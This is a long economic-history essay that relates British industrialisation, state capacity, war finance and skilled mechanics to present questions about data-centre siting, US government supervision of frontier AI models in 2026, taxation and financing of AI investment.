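Local refusals can stop very large projects. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a proposed one. The same month, a Virginia judge voided the zoning approval for the Digital Gateway, a plan for more than 2,000 acres of data centres in Prince William County, because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, estimates that opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. But a developer who loses one site can often build on another.

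No single council can block the data centre industry, because a data centre needs only one willing community with enough land and power. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer then changed the design to use less water and pursued the project outside the city limits.

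Power lines are more like canals, because they need consent all along the route. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and began construction in 2023. They needed approval from federal land managers and both states, and New Mexico's regulators rejected one application in 2018 before approving the project in 2022. New power stations also wait to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American plant that started operating in 2023 had applied for a connection about five years earlier.

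Governments have tried to shorten these waits, but few of their measures do as much as an eighteenth-century private act. An American executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer them federal land, but it did not overrule county zoning boards or state utility commissions. Since 1947, builders of interstate gas pipelines with a federal permit have been able to force the sale of land. Most interstate power lines still need the agreement of each state they cross.

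Britain has a closer equivalent in the Planning Act 2008, which lets a minister issue a development consent order that replaces several permissions and can authorise compulsory purchase. The government has opened this route to large data centres. The order can give a company permission to build, but the site still needs a grid connection.

The old acts also had broad support among those whose rights they changed, and fast-track measures do not create such support. Works in Progress describes modern schemes in Japan, Taiwan and Korea that let a large majority of landowners agree to rebuild a district and share the gain. Data centres are harder to fit into such a scheme because the neighbours may face noise, demands on their water supply or higher electricity bills without owning any of the land. Unlike most English villagers in 1750, they can also vote. A developer could offer them cheaper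 power or a share of the tax revenue, but someone would have to decide which neighbours qualify and how much compensation is enough.

Companies can also avoid part of the wait. From 2024 the AI company xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, instead of relying only on the grid. Residents objected to the pollution, and xAI had to seek an air permit from the county health department, which approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025.

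## Taxes, war and the capacity of states

The Parliament that rearranged so much English land after 1688 also voted money for a long series of wars, mostly against France. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer called the result a fiscal-military state, one that taxed and borrowed heavily to fight. Few governments of the time had as much state capacity, the ability to raise taxes, enforce law and carry out decisions. Whether this helped industry is harder to establish, because war also destroyed wealth and took workers and savings away from other uses.

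### Excise officers, Parliament and the navy

Brewer writes at length about the excise, a tax on goods made inside the country, such as beer, salt, soap and candles. Many rulers sold private financiers, called tax farmers, the right to collect a tax and keep whatever they collected above an agreed price. England ended this practice for the excise in 1683 and hired salaried officials instead. Excise officers learned to calculate the volume of a vat, visited breweries and workshops on regular rounds, and recorded their measurements in a book. Supervisors checked the books by measuring again, and the head office moved officers between districts to keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they taxed. The excise had about 1,200 staff in 1690 and almost 5,000 in the early 1780s.

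Parliamentary consent made it easier to set high taxes. Dincecco and Katz explain in *State Capacity and Long-Run Economic Performance* that kings gained glory from victory and rarely lost their thrones after a defeat, so they wanted more war than the people who paid for it. Wealthy taxpayers therefore resisted new taxes unless they could control how the king spent the money. After 1688 the English Parliament had that control.

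*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) puts the military share of government spending in early modern Europe at 80% or more on average. In 1780, England had 188,000 soldiers and sailors, 109,000 of them in the navy. Even a smaller warship cost more than the entire capital of the largest industrial companies.

The economic historian Patrick O'Brien estimated in 1988 that British taxes rose from 3% of national income in 1688 to 18% in 1810. Britain was at war with Napoleon in 1810, so the later figure shows what the state could raise in an emergency. Towards the end of the eighteenth century, customs and excise supplied nearly 70% of the revenue. Officials could collect these taxes at ports and from brewers and manufacturers without assessing every household's income.

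### Britain and its rivals

Ma and Rubin (2017), in *The Paradox of Power*, compare the yearly revenue of central governments per inhabitant, first in silver and then in the number of days an unskilled labourer would have to work to earn it:

| | Silver, 1700–49 | Silver, 1750–99 | Days' wages, 1700–49 | Days' wages, 1750–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 161 g | 171 g | 24.1 | 22.8 |
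| England | 94 g | 158 g | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| France | 47 g | 66 g | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| China | 7 g | 4 g | 2.3 | 1.3 |

In the later period, England collected well over twice as much tax per head as France measured in silver, but only about a tenth more measured in days' wages, because English wages were higher. Silver is the better guide to a government's ability to hire foreign troops or buy naval supplies, while days' wages come closer to measuring the burden on taxpayers. By either measure, the Dutch paid the most and the Chinese paid very little.

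Taxation rose before industrialisation. Karaman and Pamuk (2011), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, found that English revenue per head, measured in silver, grew more than twentyfold between the mid-sixteenth century and the end of the eighteenth. Across eleven states, they found no conclusive evidence that those with representative assemblies raised more than authoritarian ones. Under the pressure of war, assemblies helped raise revenue in commercial, urban countries such as England, while authoritarian rule worked better in rural ones such as Prussia.

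China's emperors faced fewer legal limits than any European king, yet they collected far less tax. Ma and Rubin suggest that the emperors' unlimited power was part of the reason. An emperor who needed money in a crisis could seize any income he knew about, so a promise of high official salaries was worth little. Officials instead accepted low pay and collected unrecorded surcharges from the peasants, which the court tolerated. One study put this unofficial income at 19 times official income. If the court had also demanded high official taxes, it would have risked a revolt. In 1724 the Yongzheng emperor began to legalise the surcharges, but once the money was officially recorded, senior officials could divert it, and the government had largely abandoned the reform by the end of the century.

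The Ottoman sultans also lost much of their revenue to those who collected it. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, cite an estimate that only a third of net tax receipts reached the central treasury in the eighteenth century.

Bet On It's *The Underbelly of State Capacity* objects to historians' contrast between China and Japan, which centralised its government after the Western threat of the mid-nineteenth century. It argues that China's failure to do the same doesn't prove that China was unable to. The objection applies less to Ma and Rubin, in whose account weak administration suited China's rulers.

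### The power to tax as an investment

A government has to train tax inspectors and compile records years before it needs the revenue for a war. In *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson therefore model the power to tax as an investment under uncertainty. People can hide part of their income in an informal economy, which limits how high the tax rate can be. The government can spend money now to raise that limit later, but it doesn't yet know what it will need the extra revenue for.

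In the simplest case all citizens count equally, and a pound that the government spends today costs them exactly a pound. Let Y be the next period's national income and α the value to citizens of £1 of public spending, which is high in war and low in peace. When α is above 1, the government taxes up to the ceiling and each pound produces a net gain of α − 1. When α is below 1, citizens are better off keeping their money, and the extra capacity sits idle. If F(x) is the cost of raising the ceiling by x, the government should invest up to the point where

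F′(x) = Y · E[max(α − 1, 0)].

The left side is the cost of the last small increase in the ceiling, and the right side is its expected benefit.

Suppose national income is £100 million, so each percentage point of tax yields £1 million. A pound of public spending is worth £3 in war and less than £1 in peace, so the government would use a higher tax ceiling only in war. If the chance of war is one half, raising the ceiling by one point is worth ½ × (3 − 1) × £1 million, or £1 million. If raising it by p points costs £0.1p² million, the last point costs about £0.2p million, and the government should stop at five points. If the chance of war is one in ten, it should stop at one.

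Besley and Persson add a second investment, in courts that enforce contracts. Better courts encourage lending, which raises national income. If income in the example rose to £120 million, the government would want to raise the ceiling by six points instead of five. A government that can tax also gains more from making the country richer, so each investment encourages the other. Political conflict gives rulers less reason to build up the tax office when they expect their rivals to inherit it and spend the revenue on their own supporters.

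The model assumes that the government never seizes property, which was the danger that worried North and Weingast. Besley and Persson found that countries with more developed tax systems also tend to have more developed credit markets, but they warn against treating this correlation as causal.

### Why war strengthened some states and broke others

Europeans had fought each other for centuries without building strong states. Gennaioli and Voth argue that this changed after 1500 because war became more expensive, which made money much more important to victory. Cannon could knock down medieval walls, so rulers paid for enormous new fortresses of earth and brick, and then for standing armies that trained all year.

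In an invented example that follows their reasoning, two rulers each collect 10 a year, and the winner of a war takes the revenue of both. One of them could spend 3 on breaking the power of the local nobles, which would raise his revenue to 14. In lasting peace, this is worth doing. If war is certain and money has no effect on who wins, he has an even chance of winning, so the reform raises his expected revenue only from 10 to 12, which is less than it costs. But if the richer side wins four wars out of five, the reform raises his expected revenue to 19.2, a gain of about three times its cost. A ruler with stronger nobles, for whom the same reform would cost 12, would still do better without it.

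Gennaioli and Voth tested this reasoning with data on 374 battles. They found that money became more important to military success over time, and that cohesive states increased their revenue while weaker ones fell behind. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth of England's in 1780. Any member of Poland's assembly of nobles could block a tax reform, and the country's neighbours eventually divided it between them.

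This is a good explanation of why strong states appeared where they did, but it does not explain why Britain industrialised first. Austria and Russia also built large armies and tax systems while their economies remained mostly rural.

### What a strong state did for industry, and what it cost

A capable state could help manufacturers by keeping order. *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* (Dincecco and Wang, 2022) includes domestic peace among the benefits of state capacity. Order was especially important to owners of expensive machinery. In 1812, for example, the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, workers who were smashing textile machines.

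National government could also create a larger market. England had no internal customs barriers, and the union of 1707 gave Scottish producers free access to English buyers. Until the Revolution, merchants in France paid duties on goods moved between some provinces. Without such barriers, a manufacturer can more easily spread the cost of a machine over many sales.

Abroad, the navy helped to conquer colonies and escorted merchant ships, including those in the slave trade. Parliament reserved much of the colonial trade for British ships. Acts of 1701 and 1721 kept most printed Indian cottons out of the home market, which made it easier for British textile makers to grow but raised the price of cloth for British consumers.

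Military orders sometimes improved civilian technology directly. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a more accurate way to bore cannon, and the boring machine he developed soon afterwards made cylinders precise enough for James Watt's steam engines. In the early 1800s the naval dockyard at Portsmouth installed some of the first machines for mass production, which cut wooden pulley blocks for ships. But cotton, the fastest-growing industry of the period, sold mainly to civilians, so naval demand cannot explain the whole change.

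The taxes and wars were a heavy burden. The excise raised the price of beer, soap and candles for ordinary families, and the wars took men who could have worked on farms and in workshops. The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1984 that government borrowing for the wars against France absorbed savings that would otherwise have paid for buildings and machines, and that this was a main reason British growth was so slow in the first decades of industrialisation. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the money would have gone into industry, or how much losing the wars would have harmed the economy.

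The Dutch Republic is the clearest evidence that a strong tax system was not enough. In the late eighteenth century its inhabitants paid almost twice as many days' wages in tax as the English did, and it had representative government, yet Britain industrialised first. One possible objection is that the Dutch provinces kept separate tax systems until 1806, so the country had high revenue without a unified fiscal state.

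### Economic growth after tax reform

Dincecco and Katz tested the importance of unified taxation with data on 11 European countries from 1650 to 1913. They recorded the year each government first applied uniform tax rates nationwide and the year parliament gained lasting control of the annual budget. They compared growth in each country before and after these reforms, allowing for shocks that hit all countries at once.

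After a country adopted uniform taxes, its income per head grew 0.17 to 0.43 percentage points a year faster, a large difference given that average growth over the period was only 0.62%. Parliamentary control of the budget had no clear effect on growth by itself, though some evidence suggests it added to the effect of uniform taxes. Higher revenue seems to account for only roughly 15% to 30% of the gain, and fewer internal trade barriers may explain some of the rest.

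Dincecco and Katz tested whether countries reformed their taxes because they were already growing. They gave each reform a false date 25, 50, 75 or 100 years earlier and found no effect on growth from the false dates. Growth also showed no clear change in the first five years after a real reform, and then rose. These results make it less likely that growth caused the reforms, but something else could have caused both. French armies, for example, brought uniform taxes to several countries and abolished guilds and old legal privileges at the same time. Dincecco and Katz state that their estimates are not causal.

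The study also offers little evidence about how industrialisation began. It dates England's unified tax system to the Norman Conquest of 1066, so it cannot compare English growth before and after the change. Most of the other countries reformed after 1789, when Britain was already industrialising. Most of the income figures for the eighteenth century are linear interpolations between estimates for 1700 and 1820. The results are best taken as evidence that a unified fiscal state helped countries catch up.

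### Supervising AI: the United States in 2026

Excise officers measured the beer themselves because brewers had reason to understate how much they had made. A government that supervises AI similarly needs its own staff and computers to test what a system can do before the developer sells it, and the legal power to act on the results. The United States has some testing capacity in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the center models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, though they do so voluntarily.

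On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and then design a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable models before release. The government could access a model for up to 30 days. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing but creates the kind of test a licensing system would need.

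Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and criticises the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold of danger. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

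The legal basis for the order against Anthropic was weak. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the Commerce Department had earlier read the rules to mean that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a release. The department could in principle have controlled the models themselves, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory licensing system with no plausible basis in statute.

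*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the United States now licenses advanced models in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) agrees and adds that the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. A developer that has seen the government remove a competitor's product will probably not treat a request as optional. Still, the evidence for a licensing system is a few cases over one summer, and without the framework's text outsiders cannot tell how far officials apply a consistent rule.

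These events showed that the government could take a model off the market at short notice, but gave much less evidence that it could reliably judge which models were dangerous. Ma and Rubin's account of China illustrates how a ruler can have great power over property and still lack a competent administration. Congress could partly remedy this by passing a law with clear standards, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to the courts. The James Madison Institute opposes a compulsory checkpoint because, it argues, later administrations would use it as a political weapon. Published rules would reduce that danger but not remove it.

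### Taxing an economy with fewer wages

A government also has to pay for this work, and most rich countries rely heavily on taxing labour. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, although part of the income tax falls on investment income. If AI systems did most work, much of the income that now goes to employees could go to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centres.

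Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. The government takes 30% of wages and 15% of profits, which gives it 18 + 6 = 24. If AI reduces wages to 20 while output stays the same, revenue falls to 6 + 12 = 18. If output also doubles, with wages still a fifth of the total, revenue rises to 36, but this is only 18% of the economy instead of 24%. Rapid growth could therefore make a government richer even without changing its tax rates. The government would fare worst if AI replaced workers without raising output much, because it would then have less money and more unemployed people to support.

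Companies can often avoid higher taxes on profits by reporting the profits in countries with low taxes. A tax on consumption is harder to avoid, and it would let countries without AI companies collect revenue when their residents buy AI services. But it wouldn't tax profits that owners reinvest in more machines, and those could be very large during a takeoff.

Data centres are easier to tax, for the same reason that grain was in early states and beer was in eighteenth-century England. Officials can easily find them and measure the electricity they use. But a high tax would discourage investment or send it abroad, unless the main countries agreed on similar rates.

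A change in who pays taxes could also affect who has influence. English taxpayers gained control over spending because the Crown could not fight wars without their money. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would need those companies' cooperation more than ordinary taxpayers'. Voters could still remove that government at an election, which most people in eighteenth-century Britain could not do.

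## Finance and the raising of capital

Even with high taxes, Britain could not pay for a major war out of current revenue, so it borrowed. Between 1692 and 1815, government debt rose from about 5% of national income to more than 200%. The financial revolution, a name popularised by P. G. M. Dickson's *The Financial Revolution in England* (1967), made this possible. It was the rise of tradable public debt, banks and securities markets after 1688, when Parliament gained control of royal borrowing. It clearly helped the state to fight, but it is much less certain whether it also helped the people who built mills and machines.

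### Debt that lenders could resell

Before the 1690s the Crown often borrowed by handing out tallies, notched wooden sticks that entitled the holder to money from a particular tax. A holder who needed cash early could try to sell a tally, but Ventura and Voth report in *Debt into Growth* that buyers typically demanded discounts of more than half its face value.

In 1694 a group of investors lent the government £1.2 million and in return received a charter to form the Bank of England, which later managed much of the state's borrowing. Parliament also began to fund its debt, setting aside the revenue from a lasting tax to pay the interest. With the interest secure, many lenders no longer insisted on a date for repayment.

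Lenders to the British government could do without a repayment date because they could sell the debt to each other. In 1751 the government introduced consols, short for consolidated annuities. From 1757, £100 of consols paid £3 a year forever. Anyone who wanted the money back sold the consols in London, for £100 if buyers accepted a 3% return or for £60 if they wanted 5%. The seller bore the loss when the price was low, and the government never had to repay the principal during a war.

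### How mills and railways raised money

Manufacturers made very little use of this financial system. Richard Arkwright, who patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769, built his first mills with money from partners, including the hosiers Jedediah Strutt and Samuel Need. An early cotton mill cost a few thousand pounds, which several prosperous partners could raise together. A mill owner could buy raw cotton on credit and sell some of the yarn before payment was due. Successful owners then put their profits into more machines.

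Banks helped mainly with everyday costs. *Banking and Innovation* (2023) argues that short-term bank loans for wages and materials let industrialists spend more of their own money on new techniques. It also notes that earlier research found little evidence that banks affected industrialisation before 1800.

The Bubble Act, in force from 1720 to 1825, made it harder to raise money from the public. A new company that wanted to sell tradable shares needed a royal charter or its own act of Parliament. Canal companies sold shares under such acts, so Ventura and Voth overstate the law's effect when they write that it in effect ended the raising of capital through new shares.

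A few partners' savings could not have financed the railways. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, cost well over half a million pounds and could earn almost nothing until the line was complete. Railway promoters therefore formed joint-stock companies, which sell shares to many investors, and obtained an act of Parliament for each one. These acts usually gave shareholders limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested. Parliament made limited liability available to companies in general only in 1855 and 1856, after the railway boom of the 1840s, so general limited liability was not a prerequisite for British industrialisation.

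### Rationed credit in wartime

*Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution* (Temin and Voth, 2005) uses the balance sheets of Hoare's Bank, a private London bank, to study what happened to private borrowers when the government borrowed heavily. Earlier researchers had looked for higher private interest rates in wartime and found little sign of them. Temin and Voth argue that interest rates were a poor measure of the effect because usury laws capped the rate on private loans at 6% until 1714 and 5% afterwards. In the early eighteenth century, Hoare's made 92% of its loans at exactly the legal maximum.

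Under such a cap, a manufacturer who expected to earn 12% from new machines could not outbid other borrowers by offering 8%. A banker who could charge no more than 5% had reason to prefer borrowers with good collateral, such as a duke with land to pledge. Temin and Voth, in *Interest Rate Restrictions in a Natural Experiment*, found that after the cap fell in 1714, the average loan became much larger and people with few connections had more trouble borrowing.

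War made credit even scarcer. Hoare's paid no interest on deposits, so customers withdrew money to buy new government bonds. The bank prepared for these withdrawals by calling in loans and refusing new ones. During the Seven Years' War, it told one client that it was not lending "to anyone on any security". Temin and Voth estimate that the higher cost of government borrowing in wartime reduced the bank's lending by 7% to 16% relative to trend.

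Industry also did worse in wars that reduced lending. In years when Hoare's lent less than its trend, industrial output relative to trend was about 9 percentage points lower in war than in peace, whereas in years when it lent more, output was about the same in both.

This supports Williamson's argument that war borrowing slowed industrialisation, though war itself could also have disrupted trade and lending. The evidence comes from a single bank, Hoare's, which had rich customers, and Temin and Voth call it "heroic" to treat the bank as representative. A refusal from a West End bank would hardly have affected a Lancashire mill owner who relied on partners and profits. Temin and Voth also think public debt may have helped private banks in the long run. Customers may have been willing to leave money on deposit partly because they expected to move it into safe bonds when the next war came.

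### Could public debt have helped industry?

Voth and Jaume Ventura later developed a more favourable view of the debt. Land made up about 74% of English wealth in 1740, and the nobility and gentry owned most of it. They seldom lent to manufacturers, and many instead spent their savings on draining or enclosing their estates, which often paid badly. Ventura and Voth cite Gregory Clark's estimate that enclosure returned an average of only 0.6% a year after costs between 1600 and 1830. Government bonds paid more, and manufacturing paid over 10%.

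In one model, landowners buy government bonds and spend less on their estates, so they hire fewer workers. This holds down wages across the economy, which raises manufacturers' profits. Manufacturers reinvest the profits because they have few other sources of funds. Public debt moves labour from farming into industry even though landowners do not lend to manufacturers.

Manufacturers do not automatically gain ground in this model, because landowners can save out of their rents as well as their profits. Let π be the amount of capital a manufacturer creates with an outlay that gives a landowner one unit. If λ is land's share of national income and α is capital's share, then without public debt the manufacturers' share of the capital stock grows only if

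π > 1 + λ/α.

Ventura and Voth set λ at 0.2 and α at 0.4, so π must exceed 1.5, and they assume it is 3. In their simulation, manufacturers hold half of the capital stock after 114 years if the government borrows 2.4% of output every year, but only 7.5% if it doesn't borrow. With borrowing, income per head falls by almost 15% over 99 years before the gain arrives.

Ventura and Voth accept that British incomes probably did not fall for so long, and describe the simulation as crude. Other parts of the argument are also doubtful. Most of the landed elite had not yet moved much wealth into government debt by the mid-eighteenth century. The model treats war spending as wasted output, but the army and navy took men out of the workforce, which would have pushed wages up.

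The model plausibly explains how Britain could industrialise despite its enormous debt. It is also compatible with the squeeze at Hoare's, because that lasted only a few years at a time, while the benefits in the model take more than a century. Ventura and Voth themselves believe Britain would have grown even faster if banks had moved savings directly from land to industry.

### Local banks after 1817

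The number of small private banks outside London grew from a few dozen in 1750 to around 700 in the 1820s. The law limited each of these country banks to six partners, and most had a single office. Heblich and Trew (2019), in *Banking and Industrialization*, used employment data from 10,528 parishes in England and Wales between 1817 and 1881 to test whether these banks made nearby industry grow.

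A simple comparison would be misleading because bankers may have chosen places where they expected industry to expand. Heblich and Trew therefore used the 69 towns where royal messengers changed horses in the sixteenth century. The Crown had placed these post towns 20 to 24 km apart along six routes from London for military and administrative reasons. The towns later attracted bankers because the routes were relatively safe for carrying gold, and in 1817 the towns were 33% more likely to have a banker.

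Heblich and Trew estimate that raising a parish's employment in finance by one standard deviation made its industrial employment grow 0.93 percentage points a year faster. Over 64 years, that difference would give the parish about 80% more industrial jobs. The effect extended less than 10 km from a bank.

The old post towns might have had other advantages, such as inns and passing trade, but Heblich and Trew found that their conclusion would hold even if being a post town had directly raised growth by about as much as being on a coalfield did. A more important limitation is that the data begin almost half a century after Arkwright's first mills. Around 1800, the industrial counties of north-west England had among the fewest country banks per head. Some jobs near banks may also have displaced jobs in other parishes, which would make the national effect smaller. Local banks therefore probably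 helped industry spread, but there is little sign that industry needed them to get started.

### How fast capital could grow

An economy's stock of capital grows by the amount people invest, minus what wears out. Let K be the capital stock, Y the year's output, I the year's investment and d the share of capital that wears out each year. The stock then changes by I − dK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

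growth of capital = (I/Y) ÷ (K/Y) − d.

If capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 1.5% of it wears out each year, investing 6% of output makes the capital stock grow by 6/2.5 − 1.5 = 0.9% a year. Investing 12% makes it grow by 3.3% a year, so doubling the investment share more than triples the stock's growth rate.

The following figures are only illustrative. Ventura and Voth report that British investment probably rose from around 8% of national income to over 12% after 1760. They cite estimates that the capital stock grew by 1% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 2% a year from 1831 to 1860. The labour force grew by 0.8% a year in the earlier period, so capital per worker barely changed.

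Reinvested profits could pay for much of such a modest increase, but relying on them limited its speed. An owner who earned 15% on a mill and reinvested two-thirds of it could expand by 10% a year, doubling the business in about seven years. With a large loan, the owner could have expanded as fast as they could find workers and customers. Finance probably partly determined how fast Britain industrialised, even though manufacturers started without much help from banks or the stock market.

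### Paying for data centres

AI companies are investing on a scale that few businesses could pay for out of profits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion. The same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Both totals include some non-AI spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

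These four companies and Oracle have also committed to spend $1.3 trillion on future leases and $1.9 trillion on other orders in later years, according to Bloomberg's count, reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the orders are unrelated to data centres.

The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations bring in. Bank analysts expected the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders to fall from $180 billion in 2025 to minus $64 billion in 2026 and minus $186 billion in 2028, according to *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial website 中财网.

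Companies can cover the gap by selling bonds or by renting a data centre that someone else builds. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana expected to cost about $27 billion. Funds run by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns the rest. Meta leases the site for an initial four years and can extend the lease. If it leaves, it may have to compensate the investors for a fall in the site's value, up to a limit.

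Smaller companies have borrowed against their chips. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with its Nvidia chips as security. Oracle plans to have suppliers finance some equipment and to have customers pay in advance, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

All these arrangements use ordinary companies, contracts and securities. Investors have funded a very rapid expansion without anything as new as the Bank of England was in 1694.

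### The return that would make growth self-financing

AI equipment can pay for its own expansion if it earns enough to replace what wears out and buy more. Let r be the cash that a dollar of equipment earns in a year after electricity, staff, taxes and other running costs, and let s be the share of that cash the owner reinvests. Investment is then s·r·K, and the formula for capital growth becomes

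growth of equipment = s·r − d.

To grow at a rate g without outside money, the equipment must therefore earn r = (g + d)/s. Chips become outdated much faster than a mill wore out. If a data centre and its chips together lose 20% of their value a year and the owner reinvests all the cash, the required returns are:

| Growth of equipment per year | Time to double | Cash return needed per year | Time to earn back the cost |
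|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 20% | 5 years |
| 10% | about 7 years | 30% | 3 years and 4 months |
| 40% | about 2 years | 60% | 1 year and 8 months |
| 100% | 1 year | 120% | 10 months |

If the owner reinvests only half of the cash, the required returns double. Cheaper chips would help by letting the same earnings buy more computing power each year, but would also reduce what older chips can earn.

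The largest companies do not publish a return for their AI equipment alone, and negative free cash flow does not prove that this return is low. Equipment that earned 60% a year could pay for 40% growth. A company that wanted 80% growth would still need 40 cents of outside money for each dollar of existing equipment, and would report negative free cash flow if it had no other income.

### Where lenders could stop the expansion

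As long as companies want to grow faster than their own cash allows, lenders and shareholders influence the pace, and they can change their minds quickly. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from Intel. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares.

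Lenders also have to consider how quickly chips lose value, because a loan against them is risky unless the borrower repays most of it within a few years. The owner of a building with a 30-year lease depends on the tenant still wanting it after several generations of chips. 中财网 reports that customers of the four largest spenders have promised to buy about $2.3 trillion of services. These commitments give lenders some reassurance, but some of the customers are AI developers that rely on investors themselves, so a loss of confidence could hurt the borrowers and their customers together.

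Borrowing for AI could make it harder for others to borrow, as borrowing for war did in the eighteenth century. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the technology companies' borrowing could raise the cost of capital for other businesses. Large companies no longer borrow under a 5% cap on interest rates, so lenders would probably raise rates as well as refuse loans.

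Outside money could not support very fast growth for long. If the four companies' capital spending doubled every year from $740 billion, it would reach almost $12 trillion after four years. The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year, and most of that already funds houses, factories, roads and public debt. Well before spending reached that level, AI would have to raise the world's income substantially, or AI earnings would have to fund most of its expansion.

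A sudden stop in lending would not destroy what companies had already built. When the railway boom collapsed in the late 1840s, many shareholders lost heavily, but trains kept running on the new lines. Data centre buildings and power connections would also remain useful for decades, though most of the chips would need replacing within a few years.

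## Skilled workers then and copyable AI workers now

Arkwright's partners could pay for a cotton mill, but they needed skilled workers to build machinery that would run all day without jamming. These workers relied on tacit knowledge, which is learned by practice and hard to write down. An apprentice usually spent about seven years with a master to acquire it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2021) credits this apprenticeship system with producing Britain's superior technical skill.

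Late eighteenth-century insurers divided the equipment of a textile mill into "millwright's work" and "clockmaker's work". Millwrights built the waterwheel and the shafts and gears that carried its power through the building. Clockmakers could cut the small, accurate gears that the spinning machines needed. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) cites a mill whose insurers in 1799 valued the millwright's work at £350 and the clockmaker's work at £950. Toolmakers supplied the files and lathes that both trades used.

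Some inventions took little skill to build. Any competent carpenter could make a spinning jenny, the first of the new spinning machines. Arkwright's machine was harder to build. He relied on the clockmaker John Kay, and an instrument maker in Warrington lent them a smith and a watch-tool maker. Samuel Crompton's mule, a later machine that spun finer yarn, began as a small wooden device with 20 to 30 spindles. The mechanic Henry Stones rebuilt it in iron, and within a few years a mule could drive 400 spindles.

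Furnace work was even harder to describe on paper. Coal varies greatly in chemistry and ash, so furnace men had to learn how their local coal behaved and how to keep a large fire evenly hot for days. The historian J. R. Harris called such skills the "knacks" of the trade. French governments spent heavily trying to copy Sheffield's steel and repeatedly failed. Yet France had the better theorists of machinery, and in 1790 a French engineer published a better account of steam engines than anything in English. Britain's advantage therefore came more from its workers' practical skills than from written knowledge.

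### Which English counties industrialised

In the published version of their paper, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) report that industry grew in counties that began with low wages and high mechanical skills. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little of this growth. The 2020 version, which gives the details for England's 41 counties, measures industrialisation mainly by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831.

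Nobody counted mechanics in the 1790s, so Kelly and colleagues used the 1851 census to find men in their sixties who worked as mechanics or toolmakers, and grouped them by county of birth. Most would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. Together with farm wages in the 1760s and access to nearby markets, this measure accounted for about 70% of the variation in textile employment. Other things equal, a county with 10% more mechanics had a textile share about a fifth larger, and a county with 10% higher wages had a share over 40% smaller. Gloucestershire dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and it lost the trade to West Yorkshire.

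Mechanics might have moved to where the mills already were. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which were lower where many masters competed for apprentices. Using only the differences in skill that these fees predicted, they found an effect of skill that was somewhat larger but much less precise. Skill did not predict employment in shoemaking, woodworking and other trades that had hardly mechanised, which is what one would expect if skill mattered because of machines.

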